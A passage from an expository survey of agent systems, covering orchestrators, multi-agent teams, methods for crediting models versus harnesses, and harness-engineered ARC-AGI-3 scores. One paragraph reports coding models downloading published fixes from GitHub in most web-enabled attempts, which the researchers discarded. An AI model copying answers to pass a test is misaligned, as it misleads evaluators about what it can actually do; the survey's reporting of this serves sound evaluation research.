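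The head has about 10,000 parameters, and the team trained fewer than 20,000 in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly because each run ends in a single right-or-wrong signal, and any one parameter has very little influence on it. The team instead used an evolution strategy, which tests about 32 slightly altered versions of the controller and averages them into the next version, giving more weight to the better ones.

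With each model limited to 4,096 tokens per reply, TRINITY solved 61 per cent of recent problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its best reported result was 86.2 per cent, a record at the time. On three of four benchmarks, its score came close to the share of questions that at least one model in the pool could answer alone. This suggests that much of the gain came from picking the right model for each question, and less from solutions that the models could only reach together.

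TRINITY's controller includes a language model as well as a 10,000-parameter head. The head can be so small because the language model has already turned the conversation into numbers that reflect its subject. Orchestrator and TRINITY show that a controller can be much weaker than the models it directs, but both controllers are far more capable than a bare loop.

Chang (2026) argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* that control is the main thing today's AI lacks. In this view, a language model is a store of patterns, and a layer above it has to select the relevant ones, check that the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of commitments and decide when to stop. One experiment shows how strongly the choice of context can affect a model. After two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, every frontier model Chang tested answered 11 to "8 −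 3".

Su and colleagues' results don't fit well with the idea that control is the main bottleneck. Replacing their trained controller with its untrained version lowered the HLE score by 6.5 points, whereas replacing the model pool lowered it by 15. Chang's coordination layer does more than choose tools, so this is only a partial test. Chang also holds that training models to reason does not supply the missing layer and only produces more fluent simulations of deliberation. OpenAI's October proofs, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, make that claim hard to defend for mathematics.

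### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs. Centralized teams have a lead agent and subagents, while agents in decentralized teams debate one another. Hybrid teams have a lead agent but also let subagents exchange messages. All had the same tools and prompts, and each team's total computing budget matched the single agent's.

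The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Lead with subagents | Debating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 32 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 per cent, so the benefit depended almost entirely on the task. In the financial tasks, one subagent could research regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the lead combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks could not be usefully divided in this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. The team used one agent to research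 the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent, and the team used up tokens on messages.

Independent agents did worst overall, solving 37.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single agent. The system only joined the agents' outputs and never compared them, so this result isn't evidence against the voting methods in the previous section.

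Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb: teams help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45 per cent of the tasks, and hurt above that. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent. The first number is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the exact threshold shouldn't carry much weight. The second is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. Still, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

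Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark. In all three model families, a weak lead with strong subagents did better than a strong lead with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, that arrangement even beat an all-strong team, by 42 to 32 per cent, but with OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams with a lead did worse than all-strong ones. In a further set of 13 mixed teams, those with a lead solved 12.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. A weak lead usually lowers performance, but it seems to do so less than weak subagents do.

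The 45 per cent rule did badly when agents had to talk to customers. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations on τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps an airline, retail or telecom customer under a written policy. They tested a team of three agents: a lead that talked to the customer, one that handled the database and one that advised on policy. The team lost to a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and field that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. On average it was 28 points behind. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, it at best drew level in those two, using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

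Part of this failure was specific to this team. The lead planned without seeing the exact format of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as ordered. Yang and Shi designed a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. The simulated customer also affected the results. In one combination near 45 per cent, the team went from a tie to a 10-point lead when a different model played the customer. Yang and Shi's results are good evidence against using this team for customer service, but weaker evidence about better-designed teams.

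Yang and Shi also review studies that hold computing budgets equal. In one, a single agent did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. In another, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a simple vote over five answers from one model, and cost up to ten times as much.

Larger groups can work if the agents don't have to read too much. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which nobody assigns subtasks. Agents publish what they find and build on each other's messages, but read only a little at a time. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and a growing share of the correct answers combined evidence from different agents. When one agent's tools returned only errors, the group did about as well as the other agents did without it. The paper attributes the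 poor scaling of other teams to the lack of a limit on how much their agents read. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each agent also had a smaller share of a fixed total budget as the team grew.

The shared map of theorem statements in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem served a similar purpose. Formal mathematics suits a team unusually well because a large proof divides into lemmas with exact statements, and Lean can check each lemma separately. Running a single agent with the same total computation would show how much the team contributed.

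### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

A team's success rate doesn't show whether its members worked together or just made more attempts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measured synergy, the information that several sources provide only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a light turns on if the results match. One coin alone gives no information about the light, but the two together determine whether it is on.

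In Riedl's guessing game, each of ten copies of GPT-4.1 proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low, not how large the group was or what the others had guessed. If all of them reacted in the same way, the total swung back and forth around the target, so some had to keep their guesses steady while others changed theirs.

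One of Riedl's tests uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be the group's total error and Xₖ the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. The score is

S = I(V now; V next round) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next round)

A positive score means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. The test can miss synergy because when several agents provide the same information, the sum counts it repeatedly, which lowers the score.

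Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. The median bias-corrected score was above zero under all three prompts. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the test at the 5 per cent level, fewer than chance would normally produce, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. A related score measured how well any three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. It was clearly positive only under the third prompt.

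None of this significantly changed the groups' success rates at the game. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had more of both. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind whenever people claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

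Riedl doesn't claim that the groups beat a single agent, and in this game they probably wouldn't. One agent choosing the whole number could halve the remaining range after every hint, while in the experiments each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8 per cent. Synergy shows that the agents form a connected system, but that system may still be less capable than one agent alone. The weakest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly failed to stop the swings, so even coordination without a controller needed fairly capable members.

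### Could general intelligence appear first in a group?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, arguing that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many AI services with limited tasks than from a single agent with broad goals.

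Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. Their main argument is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized agents, which routers and common communication standards then connect. Because a better controller could make such a network generally capable quite suddenly, perhaps without anyone noticing, they also propose safeguards for whole networks.

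Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse trends, and A writes the summary. They say the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

But these agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give agent A all the tools. Kim and colleagues did roughly this in their financial benchmark, where single agents had the same tools as the teams. The single agents solved 35 per cent of the tasks and the centralized teams 63 per cent, so the teams improved an ability that single agents already had to some degree.

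Tomašev and colleagues would recognize a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, over a range of abilities broad enough to count as general. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Whether a network meets the first condition depends on what each agent is allowed to use. No single call to MAKER's model could have produced its million moves, but one agent with a code interpreter could have. Any test of a network would therefore have to give the single agent the same tools and budget as the network.

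The hypothesis also assumes that single models fall well short of general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence the mix of expert-level answers and trivial mistakes in existing models, and the finding that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person about three hours. Later results weaken the second point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI work that includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. Some such work uses many agents, but OpenAI's October proofs mostly did not.

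These successes are in mathematics and software, where programs can check much of the work, so they don't show that one model can do everything people routinely do. A model may still lack something basic, such as long-term memory, that other components could supply. However, the best single models are closer to general intelligence than they were in 2025, so other components have less to add.

The successful teams in this section also don't look much like a patchwork of specialists. Riedl's groups and most of Kim and colleagues' teams used copies of one model, and ScaleMAS scaled up with a single small model. Copies can divide up reading and work in parallel, but they have the same weaknesses. ToolOrchestra and TRINITY combine different models, but Orchestrator's lead over GPT-5 was small. Genewein and colleagues, who like Tomašev's team work at Google DeepMind, place large groups of agents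 after human-level AGI, as one of four routes from there to superintelligence.

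## Measuring how much the model, the harness and the tools contribute

In the ToolOrchestra team's tests, replacing the trained controller lowered the score much less than replacing the pool of models. Researchers use swaps like these to estimate how much each component contributes, but the credit a component gets depends on what else is in the system and how they divide the total. They mostly use ablation, the Shapley value or variance partition, which measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same system.

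### Removing one component

In an ablation, researchers run the full system, run it again without one component and compare the scores. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its harness had five optional components: planning instructions, tool use, working memory, structured reasoning, and reflection after each step. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agent got 24 per cent right with all five components and 42 per cent without planning, so adding the planning instructions to the other four components lowered its score.

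Ablation needs only one extra configuration per component, but it measures a component's effect only when all the others are present. If a system has two search engines that return the same pages, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though the system would fail without both. If a model and a code interpreter can solve a task only together, removing either one makes the system fail, so each gets full credit and the total is 200 per cent.

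To measure a component's contribution, the test tasks must also make use of it. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) presents a small harness for medical tasks with three mechanisms that can be switched off separately. One summarises older messages, but only when the context window fills up, so switching it off has no effect on short tasks, even though it may be useful on long ones.

### Averaging over every combination

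The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the winnings of a group among its members. For a composite system, let v(S) be the success rate when only the components in the set S are present. With n components in total, component i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, one adds the components in a random order, notes how much the success rate changes when i arrives, and averages this over all orders.

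When a model and an interpreter can solve a task only together, whichever is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the shares add up to the whole. Two identical search engines, either of which is enough, also get half each, because whichever is added first contributes everything. The shares are the same whether both parts are necessary or either one is enough, so a developer who wants to save money can't tell from them whether one part can be removed.

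The number of configurations doubles with each component, so five components need 32 and twenty need more than a million. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reduces the work by sampling, testing about 130 configurations instead of 256 for an agent with eight tools. When the agent was asked to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, its calculator received a value between 0.74 and 0.98. The method measures how closely each answer resembles the one the agent gives with all its tools, not whether it is right, so a tool that reliably misled the model would also score highly.

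*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's modules instead of removing them, because an agent can run without a planning instruction but not without a model. The agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and each runs either on the model being tested or on a weak default, Llama3-8B. A module's credit is its improvement over that default, so a stronger default would probably reduce that credit.

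### Five components in 32 combinations

Liu ran all 32 combinations of the five components on 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The HotpotQA score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. The table gives the Shapley values for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
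| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use accounts for about 70 per cent of the total of the absolute values. Planning has a negative value on both benchmarks, though on HotpotQA the 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero (−0.055 to −0.003). The best combination on GSM8K was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 43 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for all five components. On HotpotQA, tool use alone did best, averaging 0.233 over ten runs, compared with 0.177 for all five.

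The GSM8K figures come from a single run, and the best score among 32 combinations is usually partly due to chance. On HotpotQA, tool use alone scored 0.284 in the run that compared all 32, well above its later average.

Tool use also gets credit for letting the agent submit an answer. The prompt text for this component includes the submission command, so agents without it had no standard way to submit one, as Liu acknowledges. Shapley values add up to the full agent's score minus the score with no components. On GSM8K they add up to 0.24, which is the full agent's score, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero. Models like this one can normally solve many school-level word problems without tools, so much of the credit for tool use on GSM8K is probably for being able to submit an answer.

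A component's average effect can also hide the fact that it helps in some combinations and hurts in others. In the single run on HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Liu concludes that developers can't rely on adding components one at a time, and writes that on GSM8K a search that did this would stop at tool use alone. That example conflicts with Liu's own table, in which adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22 to 33 per cent.

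Adding components harmed stronger models less. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 on HotpotQA and all five components scored 0.398. Liu's components are also only blocks of text in a prompt, and each agent had only four steps, so planning and memory could help little. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) cites an ablation of a coding harness with a working long-term memory. The improvement in that ablation came from memory, tools and the code that runs between model and tools, not from the system prompt alone.

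### Comparing many systems at once

Variance partitioning takes a table of scores for several models in several harnesses and measures how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the harness. Suppose two models each run in two harnesses and solve these percentages of tasks.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
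| Average | 60 | 50 | 55 |

One model averages 15 points above the overall average of 55 and the other 15 points below it. For the harnesses, the difference is 5 points either way. If these effects added up, model A in harness 1 would score 55 + 15 + 5 = 75. It scores 80, and the extra 5 points come from the pairing of that model with that harness. The other three combinations also differ from their predicted scores by 5 points. Squaring the effects gives 225 for the model, 25 for the harness and 25 for the pairing, or 82, 9 and 9 per cent of the total.

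Running each pair of model and harness more than once adds a fourth share of the variance, which comes from differences between runs of the same pair. Wang and colleagues ran each of five open models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its pairing with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. No harness was best for all models and tasks.

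### Two coding leaderboards

Public leaderboards have far more data, but the teams that submit results choose their own combinations. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a system solves one if its change to the code passes hidden tests. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of it using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. If P is the probability that a run solves a task, the model is

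log(P / (1 − P)) = model + harness + pairing − difficulty

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) had already split ability into a model part and a harness part. Bulut added a term for the pairing of the two and analysed 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, mostly with five attempts per task. The benchmark has 89 tasks that a system does by typing commands in a terminal. The table gives shares of the variance in ability, in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals where Bulut reports them.

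| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 81 (54–93) | 14 (2–39) | 5 (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 88 (82–93) | 8 (4–14) | 4 (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is misleading because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one harness. If a company runs its model only in its own harness, a good score could be due to either, and how much is attributed to each depends largely on the statistical assumptions. The crossed runs are those left when every model appears in at least two harnesses and every harness has at least two models. Only 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified meet this condition, so the intervals are wide. In these runs, the harness term was not statistically significant.

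A more practical measure is whether knowing the harness improves predictions of the success rate. Bulut's method predicted success rates for runs whose model and harness had each appeared in other runs, but never together. On SWE-bench, its predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the harness didn't help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness helped slightly, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

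These shares depend heavily on which models are compared. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their success rates range from 0.4 to 79 per cent. Models improved so much over that time that they account for most of the spread. This year's best models span a much narrower range. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), one model's score on SWE-bench Verified can vary by up to 29.8 points between harnesses, which is more than the gap between the first and thirtieth entries. This is compatible with Bulut's 81 per cent because the two figures describe different sets of systems.

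The measured effect of pairing a particular model with a particular harness also depends on which other models are compared. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses. In one pairing, the model scored 4.6 points higher than its own average and the harness's average would predict. Leaving a different model out of the analysis reduced that difference to 1.9 points.

The harness seems to matter more on other benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from nine benchmarks covering web browsing, science, programming and customer service, and found a probability of about 50 per cent that models varied more than harnesses. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so this is weak evidence that models and harnesses matter equally, but it is a reason not to treat Bulut's 80 to 90 per cent as a general figure.

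Bulut also warns that the results are not causal, because teams choose their models and harnesses together. Bulut removed two SWE-bench runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores, including one file that marked every task as failed. Including these runs made the pairing variance more than five times as large.

### Swapping the harness or just running it again

Two runs of the same system rarely solve exactly the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the scores of ten runs of one system on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. A difference between harnesses based on single runs may therefore be mostly due to chance.

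Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode are full products that have special file tools and automatically shorten long conversations. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed a median of 13 per cent of outcomes, the same as rerunning the system unchanged. Across four models on a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

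Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, over two runs. Differences in cost also depended on the model: the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, but the difference was under 10 per cent for others.

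In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts. An ablation would have shown that web access greatly improved software repair, but much of that improvement would have come from copying the answer. They discarded the runs and cut off the network.

Many other comparisons find that the ranking of models changes with the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench tasks in one harness and lost in three others, by up to 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model and a MiniMax model swapped places on 45 software tasks when the harness changed. That reversal is weak evidence, because Liu and Han calculate that with so few tasks, a real difference of a dozen points would be detected only about half the time. On the 642 tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026),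 the gap between the best and worst of three harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling.

The evidence for customer service is weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The same model's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.267 between harnesses. But each combination of model and harness ran only once on 15 tasks, so the largest difference amounts to four tasks, and the team notes that chance could produce differences of this size.

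### Which models benefit from an elaborate harness

If a harness can make up for a weak model, the weakest models should gain the most from it. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, two harnesses (mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and three benchmarks.

On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where most changes affect a few functions, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. The oldest model gained almost nothing from OpenCode, those in between gained more, and the newest scored 34.3 per cent with OpenCode and 33.7 with mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complicated harness, but that a very good model no longer needs one for routine repairs.

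The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. ProgramBench requires a system to rebuild a whole program from scratch, and GitTaskBench requires it to work out how to use an existing code repository for a new purpose. On both, only the stronger models consistently did better with OpenCode. This is evidence that a good general-purpose harness is not enough to make a weak model capable of open-ended tasks. The samples were small, at 70 and 54 tasks, and several of the differences on SWE-bench Pro are no larger than those between repeated runs.

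Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the strongest model of each family.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
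| Shortening of old context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Explicit planning brought small gains for both models, whereas it had a negative value in Liu's experiment. The two results are hardly comparable, because the planning component here was a to-do list that the model could update during a run of a hundred steps or more. Subagents for general roles such as requirements analysis lowered the scores.

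The separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific subagents add up to 10.5 points for Qwen, but the full set of components added only 7.4. The difference may come partly from components that lowered the score and partly from components that did the same job. Adding components to a minimal harness can't separate these explanations. Testing every combination could, but with six components, counting both kinds of subagent, that would mean running an expensive benchmark on 64 configurations.

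The gains also depended on how the model used its tools. When rebuilding jq, a program for processing data, the agent in mini-SWE-agent tried out the original program 133 times and passed 25 per cent of the tests. With the full harness, it tried out the original 43 times and passed 68 per cent. When rebuilding a calendar program, it tried out the original only 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62 per cent of the tests, compared with 45 times and 75 per cent with the full harness.

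### Parts that every system shares

A variance partition can only give credit to things that differ between the systems being compared. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses, including Codex, and found an agent loop in every one. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. The three harnesses that Liu and Han compared are all among the eleven, so a variance partition of their results would give the loop no share, even though without it the models could not open a file and every run would fail.

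Bulut's 14 per cent for the harness is therefore the share due to differences between harnesses. It doesn't mean that a model would keep 86 per cent of its ability without a harness. The share for models likewise leaves out everything that all the models have in common, including what they learned from similar text.

An ablation would show how important the loop is, but ablations and Shapley values can't determine how to divide credit for an interaction between parts. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 of 30 problems alone and 25 with its language model, which only proposes points and so proves nothing alone. The Shapley value gives the engine (14 + 25)/2 = 19.5 problems and the model (0 + 11)/2 = 5.5. The 11 extra problems needed both parts, and the formula splits them equally because it gives equal weight to both orders of adding the parts. A team that started with the engine would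 credit all 11 to the model, while a team that started with the model would credit all 25 to the engine. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one of these accounts, because they are all consistent with the same scores.

### Who makes the decisions

Zhang and colleagues found that the language model added little to the score on ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. Two leading models from different companies both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

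The harness controlled all the important steps, including when to retry and what to remove, so the model had almost nothing to decide. The scoring also checked only the form of the submission, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. Correcting the scoring alone did not change the ranking. All seven models tested still had perfect scores, because the harness had done the work correctly.

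When Zhang and colleagues also gave the decisions to the models, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974. Not every zero reflects bad decisions. Llama-3.3-70B could download most of the records but then submitted an empty list, and copying out a long list is a different skill from handling a faulty service. Moving a decision from the harness to the model can therefore also change the task.

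From this they conclude that a score is the model's own only if the harness leaves the model every decision the test is meant to measure. Otherwise, the score belongs to the composite system. This criterion is more useful than a percentage of variance for judging which component's competence a score reflects, because it is based on what each component did during the run. In the spreadsheet example, the model chose the method and the interpreter did the exact arithmetic.

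Many purposes don't require separating the model's contribution from the harness's. Guo and colleagues argue that agent performance belongs to the pairing of model and harness, and Hardy and colleagues' results support this for anyone choosing a complete system. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine benchmarks ranked model-harness pairs with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. If a model does unusually well in one harness, that result is useful to someone buying the pair, but it is a source of error when measuring the model's general capability. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because finding out how a model does in other harnesses requires running it in them.

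## Human knowledge built into the harness

A harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the task, as MAKER's prompts contained the Tower of Hanoi strategy. The best evidence on how much of a system's competence its designers can supply comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems.

### Games without instructions

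The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting and then plan a way to the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games draw on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

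The benchmark aims at the learning sense of intelligence, so the score depends on how quickly a player works out each game. The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the formula. If a good first-time human player needs h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, the system scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions. Between moves, a system can reason or run code for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

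Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says people can solve all of the games. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models on the semi-private games, with 0.5 per cent.

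### Harnesses for games their designers knew

Before the launch, the Foundation had outside researchers build harnesses with access to only three of the public games. A team from Duke University let the model run Python code over a log of everything it had seen and done. A single board has 4,096 cells, so the full history of a game soon becomes too long for a context window, and the code let the model retrieve only the parts it needed. On the three games the team knew, the system took about as many actions as people did.

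The Foundation then ran the harness on the rest of the public set. Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from zero without the harness to 97.1 per cent with it, but its score on the game BP35 was zero either way. The technical report treats this as clear evidence that success with specially engineered harnesses doesn't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. But the researchers had worked with only ls20, ft09 and vc33, so by the report's own account TR87 was also new to them, and the harness did carry over to that game.

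Another score suggests that quite a lot carried over. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists an agent by the same Duke team with a March score of 50.2 per cent on the 25 public games. If this agent was the harness built on three games, and it scored perfectly on those three, it must have averaged about 43 per cent on the other 22.

In April the Foundation added its own "Human Intelligence Harness" to the community leaderboard. It scored 95.3 per cent on the public games, and the Foundation credited the result to human intelligence built into the harness. The Foundation also released a program that scores 100 per cent on these games by replaying human solutions. Replaying them is no use on a new game, because all of the competence came from the people who solved the old ones.

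The technical report describes two ways designers can inflate a score. They can use knowledge of the particular games in the test, or, if they know only what kind of game to expect, they can add suitable strategies to the harness or train a model on thousands of similar games. The Foundation wants to exclude both, because its official leaderboard is supposed to indicate how general AI systems are, and people tested at its centre get no such preparation. At release it therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It also expects that truly general ideas from harnesses will end up in AI companies' products anyway. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first used with GPT-3 and which led to OpenAI's o1.

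### The Strands comparison

Later in 2026, the team behind Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, reported in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with their harness. The same model scored 30.16 per cent on the official test. The team attributes the difference to intelligence that a model leaves unused without a harness.

The two scores come from different games. Strands ran 25 games, the size of the public set, and outsiders have no access to the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30.16 per cent as a verified score for July 24, and under ARC Prize's testing policy verified scores come from the semi-private set. Nobody can simply convert one score into the other, because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its technical report but as harder in its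 current policy. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

The Strands harness almost certainly helped Opus 5 a great deal, but the 70-point difference doesn't measure how much. The harness is also less neutral than the title suggests. Developers use its basic loop and tools for other work, but the team added code for this benchmark, including a log of every board and a required file format for planned moves. Much of the added code follows PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers had helped the Foundation test ARC-AGI-3 early on.

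In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent on the same games in the official test. The comparison somewhat favoured Schema, because whenever a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. These reruns could hardly account for most of the 82-point gain, but the experiment can't rule out that studying the public games, which had been open to everyone for months, helped the designers.

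### OpenAI's objection and the two official harnesses

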